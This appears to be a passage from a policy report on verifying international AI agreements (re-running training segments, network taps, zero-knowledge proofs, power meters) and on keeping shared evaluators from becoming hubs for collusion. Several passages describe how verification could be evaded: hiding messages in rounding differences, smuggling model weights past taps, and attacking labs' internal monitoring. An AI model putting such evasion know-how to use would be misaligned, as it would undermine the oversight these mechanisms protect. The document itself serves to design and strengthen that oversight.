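A company saves copies of its model during training, along with the data and settings it used. The verifier picks a few segments of the training run at random, and a secure data centre repeats them to see whether the results match. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests using a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, where neither can take the other's data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this kind of partial re-running as moderately feasible within one to five years.

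One obstacle is that AI chips add many numbers in parallel and round the results, so a different order of addition gives a slightly different answer. If a verifier accepts near matches, a company could hide messages or extra work in the differences. Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that most of this apparent randomness disappears when the verifier knows conditions such as the type of chip, the software versions, the number format and how the work was divided among chips. With these fixed, repeated runs of a finished model gave identical results down to the last bit. The one condition that keeps changing is how many requests the chip processes together, which a company can record as one extra number each time.

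Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicted the exact results of several generations of Nvidia chips, so a verifier may not need the same hardware. Some software for compressed models still produced random differences. The experiments covered running models but not training them, which is harder to repeat exactly because far more chips have to combine their results.

The verifier does not need to repeat much. If a company misreports a fraction f of its records and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is

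1 − (1 − f)^k.

With 3,200 checks, a verifier has a 96% chance of catching a company that misreports 0.1% of its records, however many records there are. If the company misreports only 0.01%, the chance falls to 27%, and the verifier needs 32,000 checks to get back to 96%.

By the same arithmetic, if faults cause one honest record in 10,000 to fail, 27% of audits with 3,200 checks will find a mismatch even though nobody cheated. Cankaya's working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, warns that treating every technical fault as a violation would destroy the agreement, but dismissing mismatches as faults would give cheats an excuse. It recommends testing the system for typical false alarms and agreeing in advance on how to investigate. The verifier then needs a third answer, "unexplained". Each stage of an investigation may also reveal more about a member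 that did nothing wrong.

### Network taps and unexplained output

Re-running a sample checks the work a company declared, but not any work it left out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes addressing this with a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. It also replaces the parts of each message that could carry a hidden code, using random numbers that the two sides generate together.

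Neither side has to trust a chip that the other made. A passive splitter in the optical fibre lets the company see exactly what the verifier receives, so it can check that only hashes get out. The company cannot use the splitter to interfere with the verifier's copy. Guards and inspections still have to ensure that no traffic bypasses the device. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would not stop secret work inside the data centre, but it would make the results much harder to take out.

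*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much hidden information could still get out. All traffic passes through an interlock, a checkpoint controlled by the verifier that records commitments to the encrypted traffic. The verifier then picks an output at random and asks the company to show that permitted work on the recorded inputs would probably have produced it. The better permitted work predicts the output, the less hidden information the output could carry.

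Suppose the permitted work gives each token (a word or part of a word) a 99% chance of being the one the company sent. Each token then leaves about 0.0145 bits unexplained, so a million tokens could hide about 1.8 kilobytes. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so smuggling it out at that rate would take roughly 450 trillion tokens. This method is much better at keeping a secretly trained model inside than at stopping short forbidden answers, because a few pages of text fit into several kilobytes. For a pacing agreement, the secretly trained model is the greater worry.

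The re-running can take place in an enclosure that either side controls, or a zero-knowledge proof can replace the re-running. The proposal is a plan for a prototype, so its security is untested.

### Proving how a model was trained

A zero-knowledge proof of training would come closest to showing only whether a company complied. The company could prove that a training run used less computation than the cap without revealing the total, the data or the model's design.

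The main problem with zero-knowledge proofs has been their cost. Baker and colleagues report an estimate that the proofs would make training about 500,000 times more expensive, so a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. Existing systems also handle only small models or single steps, and they convert the calculation into a different kind of arithmetic from the one the chips use.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that a proof system can avoid most of the computation by never repeating the whole run. Before training, the company commits to its data, its starting model and its design. During training, it publishes hashes of selected intermediate results, while a tap records hashes of the traffic between machines. The verifier then picks a step at random. The company repeats that step on its own chips and proves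 that the results fit both the hashes and the declared procedure.

They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, mostly because the chips would have to produce exactly repeatable results. The estimate excludes the cost of generating the proofs. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. The first version would not cover training across several data centres, reinforcement learning after the main training run, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token. These gaps are large because many leading models rely on these techniques. The case for feasibility is plausible, but none of the main cost figures comes from a working system.

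### Power meters and people

A meter on the power supply is much simpler, and a company cannot alter its readings by changing the software on its chips. However, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that a verifier can learn little from power readings alone about how much computation a machine has done. Using measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, they calculated that in the worst case a verifier could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips perform some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. A deliberate attempt to hide work concealed at least 41%. The limit on hidden computation fell to 5.9% in the most restricted case, which includes letting the verifier re-run the declared work. Meters are therefore useful in addition to re-running the work, but they are a poor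 replacement for it.

The summary of the AViD workshop suggests that the imprecision of power readings can be an advantage when the parties worry about leaks. But power use, like computing power, tends to follow sales, so the verifier should keep the readings private and report only whether they fit the declared work.

None of these devices can check a data centre that nobody knows about. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours international limits on AI, describes a simulation study which found that training spread across many small sites could exceed every existing or proposed limit on computation. The study's suggested remedies include tracking chips, restricting unregistered hardware and supporting whistleblowers.

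Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, although their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A whistleblower can also reveal far more than whether a violation occurred. A safety agreement should therefore give staff a confidential channel for reporting breaches of its listed terms, and the people who receive the reports should not pass on anything else to rivals.

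Using several independent methods makes cheating harder. If two methods each catch 70% of violations, and their failures are unrelated, together they catch 91%. But each method can also leak information, so a designer should add one only if the extra detection is worth the added risk of a leak.

### What states can verify now

Harack, Trager and colleagues assess how well states could verify several kinds of AI agreement now and after five years of serious effort.

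| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or supply AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same limit |
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

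A pacing agreement between states would be a form of regulating computation in data centres. The assessment allows for some unfavourable conditions, including efficient training across scattered sites, rapid improvement in training methods, and military use of AI that states want to keep secret. According to the assessment, devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install, while new features inside chips would take several years. It leaves many questions open about the cost and difficulty of recording network traffic at scale.

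Baker and colleagues also expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based and network-based methods until researchers make substantial progress. Rival states that wanted to pause now would have to rely mostly on intelligence, information from staff and simple inspections, which might be enough for a rough limit on very large training runs. Compliance is easier to verify among companies in one country, because a court can order them to hand over documents and can punish false statements.

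### How yes-or-no answers add up

A report limited to "complied" or "did not comply" carries at most one bit of information, and usually less because people already expect one of the two answers. If rivals are already 95% sure that a company complied, the report gives them about 0.29 bits on average.

But a series of such answers can reveal almost anything. Suppose company B's latest training run used 700 units of computation, and company A knows only that the figure is between 0 and 1,024. A can ask the verifier yes-or-no questions, using each answer to choose the next question.

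| Question | Answer | What A now knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did B use more than 512? | Yes | 512 to 1,024 |
| More than 768? | No | 512 to 768 |
| More than 640? | Yes | 640 to 768 |
| More than 704? | No | 640 to 704 |

Each answer halves the range, so after ten questions A knows B's figure to within one unit in a range of 1,024, although the verifier answered truthfully and never reported a number.

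If A had to choose all ten thresholds before hearing any answers, it could at best divide the range into 11 parts of about 93 units each. If the agreement had a single fixed cap of 800, A would learn from ten quarterly reports only that B stayed below 800 each time. Designers should therefore fix the thresholds in advance and base them on danger.

Limiting the number of questions also matters, but is not enough. An agreement with three terms and quarterly reports produces up to 60 answers in five years, and ten well-chosen ones are enough to find B's figure. Members could get more answers by proposing small changes to the cap, or by making accusations that lead to further checks. The verifier should count those answers toward the limit, and put the same questions to every member on the same dates.

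A report can also leak private information through details that look harmless. *VeriRouter* (2026), which describes a way to prove that an AI service chose a model according to its stated policy, notes that a proof's public size settings can reveal roughly how large the private workload was. The time it takes to produce the proof may reveal more, and repeated questions may let someone work out the private policy. A safety verifier could reduce these leaks by using one proof size for every member and publishing results on a fixed schedule. A network tap that sends one hash for each message would similarly reveal changes in customer demand through the number of hashes.

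### Lessons from clean teams

Companies that plan to merge have a similar problem. They need each other's prices, costs and customer lists to value the deal and plan for it, but they remain competitors until it closes. Many therefore use a clean team, a small group of outside advisers or employees who have no part in pricing or sales. The team studies the sensitive data and gives managers only summaries. Employees on the team often agree to stay out of competing roles for some time if the deal falls through.

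Courts and regulators treat this separation as important. In *Omnicare v. UnitedHealth* (2011), a US appeals court found too little evidence that two merging insurers had conspired, partly because they had exchanged prices mostly as averages and through lawyers. In 2018, the European Commission fined the telecoms company Altice €124.5 million for starting to carry out its purchase of PT Portugal before the deal was approved. Altice had received detailed, commercially sensitive information outside any confidentiality agreement.

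A yes-or-no verifier works on the same principle as a clean team, but it can be stricter. A clean team writes its summaries in words, which can convey more than the team intended, and its members remember what they saw. As Harack notes, people can write a program that keeps and sends nothing beyond what the task requires, and both sides can inspect it before it runs. But a safety agreement may last for years, while a clean team usually works for months, so small leaks have more time to add up.

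Clean teams stop merging companies from misusing information before the deal closes, but they don't prevent harm from the merger itself. Competition authorities still have to decide whether the merger should go ahead.

### The same methods can check a price

Suppose the sellers in the earlier pricing game agree never to charge less than 70. Each gives the verifier a hash of every invoice. The verifier picks invoices at random, checks them in a secure data centre and reports only "complied" or "did not comply". With 3,200 checks, it has a 96% chance of catching a seller that gave secret discounts on 0.1% of its invoices. Stigler thought such discounts were hard for a cartel to detect.

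Auditing invoices at the end of every period could sustain a cartel that would otherwise fail. Sellers with a discount factor of 0.5 can keep the high price only if they catch price cuts within one period. The audit would probably meet that condition, even if price cuts had previously gone unnoticed for a year.

Privacy would also help a cartel, because sellers who distrust each other would no longer have to share their customer lists, and investigators would find fewer incriminating documents. If the verifier reports only yes or no, rivals in a safety agreement cannot use the checks to learn each other's prices, customers or plans. But the verifier can check a minimum price as easily as a training cap, so protecting buyers requires limiting the terms an agreement can include.

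A designer can build that limit into the verifier's program, which should reject market data such as invoices, just as a commitment device should. Someone other than the members should compare the program with the list of approved terms before it runs and again after every update. They can inspect the program without seeing any company's data.

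## Choosing a shared intermediary that does not become a hub for collusion

The verifier in the previous section could be a program that reports only "complied" or "did not comply". For now, people do most of the checking, and a few organisations check several rival AI developers at once. Such an organisation could become a hub for collusion, because it learns things about each developer that the others would like to know and all of them listen to its advice.

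### Why the rim is hard to prove

Lawyers describe hub-and-spoke collusion as a wheel. The hub is a supplier, customer or adviser that the rivals share, the spokes are each rival's dealings with the hub, and the rim is an agreement among the rivals themselves. US courts can condemn the scheme per se as price fixing if there is a rim. Otherwise, there are only separate contracts between companies at different levels of a market, which courts usually judge by the rule of reason.

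Plaintiffs rarely have direct evidence of a rim, because the rivals did not need to talk to each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which listed all eight names and asked them to make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for films that had already had their first run. The distributors largely went along. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement among them, since each knew that the others had received the proposal and each risked losing business if it complied alone. In the Apple e-books case (2015), an appeals court relied on similar reasoning and on evidence that Apple had told publishers how many of their competitors had signed.

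Similar conduct by companies that share an intermediary does not always show that they colluded. In *In re Musical Instruments* (2015), guitar makers adopted similar advertising rules after pressure from Guitar Center, the largest retailer. The appeals court rejected the claim that the makers had agreed with one another, because each had its own reason to please its most important customer.

These cases suggest asking whether a company's promise would make sense if its rivals promised nothing. The common-auditor version of coordinated pausing does badly on this test, because no developer would agree to pause when a rival's model fails unless the rival had accepted the same duty. A plaintiff could therefore point to the contracts as the rim, the agreement among rivals that connects the spokes. A promise to pause only when the developer's own model fails passes the test, as does a developer's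 independent decision to let evaluators in. Holland & Knight compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks.

European law makes it easier to establish an agreement among the competitors using a hub. In *Eturas* (2016), the administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting. The hub can be liable too. The consultancy AC-Treuhand organised meetings and handled sales data for cartels in plastics additives, and in 2015 the court upheld the fines against it, although it sold no additives itself.

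### Harrington's model of a pricing adviser

Joseph Harrington's *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (2022) examines what price a third party would build into software it sells to competing firms. The software lets a firm adjust its price when demand changes. The developer chooses the design that maximizes its own profit, knowing that each firm can refuse to buy the software.

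Harrington finds that this developer would not raise the average price, but would make prices respond more strongly to demand than they would under competition. That raises the firms' profits and hurts buyers.

Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells a − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. The number a is equally likely to be 48 (weak demand) or 72 (strong demand). A seller without software cannot tell whether demand is weak or strong, so it charges the same price in both cases.

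| How the sellers set prices | Price when demand is weak / strong | Average profit per seller | Buyers' average surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No software | 20 / 20 | 800 | 1,744 |
| Each uses its own software | 16 / 24 | 832 | 1,664 |
| Both buy from one developer | 14 / 26 | 836 | 1,636 |
| Full cartel | 24 / 36 | 936 | 936 |

The developer can charge each seller up to 36, the difference between the 836 a seller earns with the software and the 800 it earns without it. The developer would sell nothing if it built in the cartel prices, because a seller that refused the software could undercut its rival with a single price of 22.5 and earn 1,012.5, more than the 936 it would earn by joining.

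Suppose the sellers agree that neither will use the software unless both do. If either refused, both would stay at 800, so each would pay up to 136 for software that recommends cartel prices, and the developer would be willing to supply it. The sellers would also have to follow the recommendations. Their agreement gives the developer a reason to design the software for their joint profit.

This is awkward for a safety pact, because the assurance contract suggested earlier has the same all-or-nothing structure. The contract is still useful for ending a race, but the intermediary should not earn more when members do. It would be safest for someone other than the members to pay the intermediary a flat fee.

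### Evidence from apartments and petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, combines data on US apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019 with hand-collected records of which management companies had adopted pricing software. Buildings with the software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in downturns than similar buildings in the same market, much as Harrington's model predicts.

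They also found that rents were higher where more landlords used the software, even in buildings that did not use it. The model does not predict this. They then tested whether the rents were better explained by each landlord maximising its own profit or by landlords using the same software maximising their joint profit. Joint profit fit the data better. They put the extra cost at about $25 a month for each of roughly four million apartments. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers used a similar approach and estimated about $70 a month.

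The gap between the two figures shows how much they depend on the model of demand. Landlords also chose whether to adopt the software, so the buildings that used it may have differed from the others in ways the data do not capture. Still, the study is the best evidence about a real hub, because the landlords fed data to a common supplier.

Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, which reported the 28% rise in margins mentioned earlier. Nobody had published a list of stations that used pricing software, so they looked for stations that suddenly began changing prices more often, in different amounts, or faster in response to rivals. Struggling stations may be more likely to adopt the software, so the team used adoption by the rest of a station's brand to isolate the software's effect.

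In the 2020 working paper, margins rose by about 9% on average at adopting stations with local competitors, and did not rise at adopting stations without any. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted. The 28% rise occurred when both adopted, and took about a year to emerge. Better forecasting alone does not easily explain this pattern, since it would also help a station that had no competitors or was the only one to adopt.

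The study of German stations provides less evidence about hubs, because the researchers did not know which supplier each station used. German stations also have to report their prices to a public database, so two separate programs could have learned to follow each other. Both studies found that one company using the software did little harm, but that harm grew as its competitors joined. That finding is more useful to a designer than either estimate. An intermediary that is harmless with one developer should therefore get a new review when it takes on a second.

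### The RealPage case and the state laws

RealPage sells the leading rent-setting software in the United States. The Justice Department and eight states sued it in August 2024 and later added six large landlords as defendants. The plaintiffs alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data on rents and occupancy, that the software used the pooled data to recommend a rent for each apartment, and that RealPage pushed landlords to accept the recommendations. RealPage denied wrongdoing.

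The department announced a proposed settlement in November 2025, without a fine or an admission. As with any settlement of a government civil antitrust suit, a federal judge had to find it in the public interest. Its main terms were:

- **Live data.** RealPage could not use competitors' confidential data when the software recommended a rent.
- **Old data.** It could train its models on such data only if the data were at least 12 months old.
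- **Geography.** Its models could not use confidential data to estimate effects for an area smaller than a state.
- **Features.** It had to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices.
- **Contact.** It had to stop collecting confidential data through market surveys, and stop discussing trends based on such data at meetings about the software.
- **Monitoring.** It had to accept a court-appointed monitor.

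The terms leave the hub in place but restrict what passes through it, and a designer of a safety intermediary needs to do the same. However, a 12-month delay does not make data harmless, because a model may learn from old records how far landlords can raise rents together, and that knowledge remains useful after the rents themselves are out of date.

Private lawsuits have had mixed results. In 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee let tenants' claims against RealPage proceed, partly because landlords had little reason to hand over confidential data unless their competitors did too. Landlords later agreed to pay more than $140 million to settle. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed pricing software from the same company. The plaintiffs did not claim on appeal that the hotels had agreed with each other, and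 the software did not pool the hotels' confidential data.

Several states have passed their own laws instead of waiting for the courts. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and prohibits coercing anyone to adopt its recommendations. The law applies whether or not the competitors' data are confidential. It also lets plaintiffs begin a case without presenting facts that rule out independent action, which makes the missing rim (an agreement among the competitors themselves) less of an obstacle. New York has banned software that coordinates rents among landlords since December 2025, and RealPage sued, arguing that the ban restricts its speech.

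These laws mostly concern prices, so they would rarely cover a safety evaluator. A scheduler that recommended release dates to several developers might come closer to being covered than its designers expected, since a release date can be a commercial term.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, is the closest thing to a hub among AI developers. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. SpaceXAI does not belong, nor does any startup.

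Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that in April the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". This means training a model on another model's answers in breach of the terms of service. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, has testified that antitrust law made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it.

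That line between detecting and countering is sensible. Evidence of a copying attempt is technical, like evidence of a cyberattack, whereas deciding together which customers to cut off would be a joint refusal to deal. Members could use it against a low-priced competitor that had bought access legitimately. Even detection carries some risk, because the details that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested sharing, such as account indicators and network origins, may reveal who a member's customers are. The Forum could reduce that risk by comparing hashes of the account details and alerting only the members where the same suspicious account appears. Each member would then decide alone what to do.

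The proposed *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would also require companies to have reasonable internal controls on using the information they receive for other purposes. A Just Security article, written by people who helped develop the proposal, describes abuse as highly unlikely under the Act's safeguards. A ban on other uses is hard to police once a rival's staff have read a document, so the Forum would do better not to send the document.

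The intermediary should send safety warnings to every developer that needs them, including those that don't pay for membership. Otherwise, a startup may have to discover a new attack alone, perhaps only after its customers have been harmed.

### What embedded evaluators see

Evaluators learn much more about their clients than the Forum does. Starting in February 2026, METR assessed the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which of their confidential evidence METR published but had no editorial control, according to the summary reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

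Some of what evaluators see would be very useful to a rival. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about an Anthropic risk report, draws on the company's internal tests of AI research ability, its monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff use its models. A competitor with those records could tell roughly how fast Anthropic was improving. According to its list of publications, METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring system in March and did the same at OpenAI in October.

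Outside evaluators gained deeper access in the autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire taking part. The terms in the table come from a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and from documents quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

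| Evaluator | What it can see | Main limits on access | Limits on publishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope | Needs approval |
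| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Six staff, four months | Redactions, and limits on using what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies, though it can share details when a safety question requires them. The embedded METR team also works apart from other METR researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects. Both measures are good protections against a shared evaluator becoming a hub for collusion.

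OpenAI's restrictions are harder to justify this way. An evaluator at OpenAI has no access to the company's internal Slack, and most conversations are with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessing team.

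A developer's Slack messages probably contain evidence of ignored safety warnings, but also release plans and sales figures that no rival's evaluator should know. Restricting which employees may talk to evaluators protects some commercial secrets but may also hide bad news. It is better to give a small team broad access to one developer and bar its members from working on any other, so that what they learn can't easily reach a competitor.

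### Who appoints and pays the evaluators

Banks do not choose their supervisors, who work for the government, but AI developers currently choose their evaluators. This gives an evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with all its clients, even if none of them bribes it.

The American Conservative says that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. It also says that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate its models.

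METR's own account neither confirms the funding claim nor rules it out. It names many donors but not Open Philanthropy, and the list ends with "many others". METR says it takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It used to be less strict, since its founder Beth Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to some donations from laboratory employees. METR also relies on free access to the companies' models for its research. That access is valuable, and the companies could withdraw it.

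The personal connection is better documented. METR's page *Holden Karnofsky*, which dates from his time at Open Philanthropy, listed him as an unpaid adviser to METR and disclosed his marriage to Anthropic's president. An adviser with no vote on METR's findings is a weaker tie than a major donor, but an evaluator of Anthropic's rivals should still avoid such ties.

The Accenture figure is wrong as stated. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity, not that one will pay the other. The worry about Accenture's independence is still reasonable, because Anthropic funds its evaluation work directly and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against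 combining evaluation with other significant business. Under Anthropic's own October criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company they assess.

The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes that Accenture's agreement is non-exclusive, so Accenture could also end up serving several developers. It advises many other businesses on using AI, and its consultants could benefit from what its evaluators learn about forthcoming models.

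None of this shows that evaluators are helping to run a cartel, and the American Conservative offers no example of an evaluator passing one developer's secrets to another developer. Anthropic says it wants government or pooled funds to pay for evaluation in the long run. That would end direct payments from developers to evaluators, but if members ran the pool, they could still choose the evaluator. A body that the developers don't control should assign evaluators and set their fees, and each evaluator should serve a fixed term unless it breaks the rules.

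### Rules for a shared evaluator

Giving every developer its own evaluator could avoid a hub, but each evaluator would have a stronger reason to please its only client, and their standards would probably diverge. A reasonable compromise is to have two or three evaluators that all apply one published standard. Each would still serve more than one developer, so the rules below would still apply.

The evaluator should collect only the information needed to answer a listed safety question. It should not collect release dates, data centre plans or, as with a commitment device, market data. If a commercially sensitive fact matters for safety, such as how much AI is speeding up research, the evaluator should read it on the developer's own systems and leave the records there.

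The intermediary should give each developer detailed findings only about itself. Rivals may need technical warnings, but these should not name the developer that prompted them. Leaving out the name gives little protection in a small group. With three developers, each rival can narrow the source to two. The warning's content therefore has to be harmless even if rivals guess its source.

Until 2023, US guidance on health care described a safe way to share price and wage data. A third party had to collect the data, they had to be more than three months old, and each published figure had to combine data from at least five providers, with none contributing more than 25%. The Justice Department withdrew the guidance, partly because modern software can infer more from such data than the guidance allowed for.

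Three AI developers could not have met that standard anyway. Suppose A, B and C plan to use 120, 90 and 60 units of training computation next year, and the evaluator publishes the average, 90. A can multiply the average by three to get the total, 270, then subtract its own 120 to learn that B and C plan to use 150 between them. If a press report reveals C's plan, A can work out B's too. With so few developers, the evaluator should not publish averages of commercial data.

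The right delay depends on how long the information stays useful. Competitors can learn little about today's vacancies from last year's rents, but a year-old plan for a data centre may show them exactly how much computing power a company will have next year. A uniform 12-month rule would be too weak for such plans, and possibly too strict for the result of a danger test.

The intermediary should have a separate team for each developer, and staff should wait, perhaps for a year, before joining a team at a rival. OpenAI's protocols include cool-off periods, and METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes other useful practices. METR uses codenames for unreleased models and lets only the researchers evaluating a model see its output. METR also warns staff that denying access to one model can reveal something about another, and that forecasting on prediction markets can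 leak what they know.

Someone still has to make sure the teams apply the same standard. A small standards group can do this with access to methods, test scores and anonymous examples, but not to the developers' schedules or research plans. Its members will often guess which developer an example came from, so they should be subject to the same waiting period.

AI agents could make separation easier, because an evaluator can run a fresh copy of an agent for each developer and delete that copy's records afterwards. But agents are not yet a good substitute for people. According to Mother Jones, the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and found that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers.

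Separation inside the organisation also offers little protection against a break-in. METR reported two security incidents in 2026 and believes that neither exposed sensitive information. An organisation that held the secrets of three rivals would be an attractive target, which is another reason to leave the records with the developers.

**Advice.** The evaluator may tell a developer that a safeguard fails the published standard and explain why. It should not say when to release a model, how long to wait, or whether to hurry. If the evaluator knows that developer B is six months behind developer A, it could reassure A by telling it to take its time, without disclosing any facts about B. The evaluator should give advice in writing so that an inspector can compare what each developer received. It should not press developers to follow advice that goes beyond the standard, or hold joint meetings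 where they discuss their schedules.

### A data-flow table for three developers

The table applies these rules to one evaluator serving developers A, B and C. "A's team" means the evaluators assigned to A, and likewise for B and C. "The regulator" means any public body with authority to receive safety reports.

| Information from A | May it go in? | Who at the evaluator sees it | What comes out, and to whom |
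| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unreleased models and their reasoning | Yes, on A's systems | A's team | Findings to A |
| Results of danger tests | Yes | A's team; scores to the standards group | Full results to A and the regulator; pass or fail to the public on fixed dates |
| Training computation | Yes, on A's systems | A's team | "Within the cap" or "over the cap" to the regulator and members on fixed dates |
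| Measures of how much AI speeds up A's research | Yes, on A's systems | A's team | Figures to A only; a conclusion about risk to the regulator |
| Newly discovered attacks or safeguard failures | Yes | A's team, then the standards group | The same technical warning to B, C and developers outside the agreement, on the same day |
| What A's employees say about breaches | Yes, on listed safety terms | A's team | Confirmed breaches to the regulator, without the employee's name |
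| Model architecture | Only if a finding depends on it | Named members of A's team | Nothing beyond the finding |
| Prices, customers, wages, release dates, data-centre plans | No | Nobody | Nothing; A's team deletes anything sent by mistake and logs the deletion |

Suppose A's new model fails a test of whether it can help with biological weapons after 87 units of training. Under the triggered cap described earlier, B and C must pass the same test before training beyond the level at which A failed. Telling them "87" would reveal the size of A's model. If the agreement had set thresholds in advance at 60, 80 and 100 units, the evaluator could tell every developer that they must pass the test before training beyond 80 units.

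B would still learn that A or C had gone beyond 80 and run into trouble. The evaluator could hide that only by delaying the warning, and B might train an equally dangerous model in the meantime. In this case the evaluator should send the warning at once. The leak is limited to a range, and the evaluator can reduce it further by refusing to say which developer failed, whether that developer has paused, or when it expects to resume.

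## Making the mechanism resistant to side deals

The rules for a shared evaluator work only if its staff follow them and the developers report honestly. Side deals can undermine both. A developer could promise an evaluator a lucrative contract for overlooking a failed test, or two developers could agree to submit false reports that back each other up.

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a desired result. The usual method is to make honesty each participant's best choice, assuming everyone acts alone. Rules designed this way can fail when two participants coordinate their lies.

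### A tax that stops one liar but not two

Suppose A, B and C have to decide whether to raise a shared training cap. The change is worth 20 each to A and B and -50 to C, so they should reject it. Nobody can check these values. Each participant reports its own value, and the change goes ahead if the reported values add up to more than zero.

A could get its way by exaggerating. In 1971 the economist Edward Clarke proposed a tax to prevent this. A participant whose report changes the outcome pays what the new outcome costs the others, according to their reports. If only A exaggerates and reports 100, the total is 70 and the change goes ahead. Without A's report the total would be −30, so A pays a tax of 30 for something worth 20 to it.

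If A and B both report 100, the total is 150. Without A's report it would still be 50, so A didn't change the outcome and pays nothing. The same is true of B.

| Reports by A, B and C | Decision | Tax | Net result for A, B and C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20, 20, −50 (honest) | Rejected | C pays 40 | 0, 0, −40 |
| 100, 20, −50 | Goes ahead | A pays 30 | −10, 20, −50 |
| 100, 100, −50 | Goes ahead | None | 20, 20, −50 |

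Even when everyone reports honestly, C pays a tax because its report overrules the other two. The tax money has to leave the group, or the participants would have a reason to manipulate the size of the tax.

This side deal needs very little trust. If B breaks its word and reports 20, A pays a tax of 30, but B gains nothing, since it gets its 20 untaxed either way. A and B also don't need to know C's exact loss. If both report more than 50, neither pays any tax, and if both report only 40, each pays 10 and still comes out 10 ahead.

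Clarke's tax shares this weakness with the other rules in its family, known as Groves mechanisms. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1979 that these rules fail against groups whose members share their information freely.

### Strong and coalition-proof equilibrium

In an ordinary equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. In 1959, the game theorist Robert Aumann defined a stricter version, the *strong equilibrium*, in which no group, even one that includes everyone, can make all its members better off by changing their choices together.

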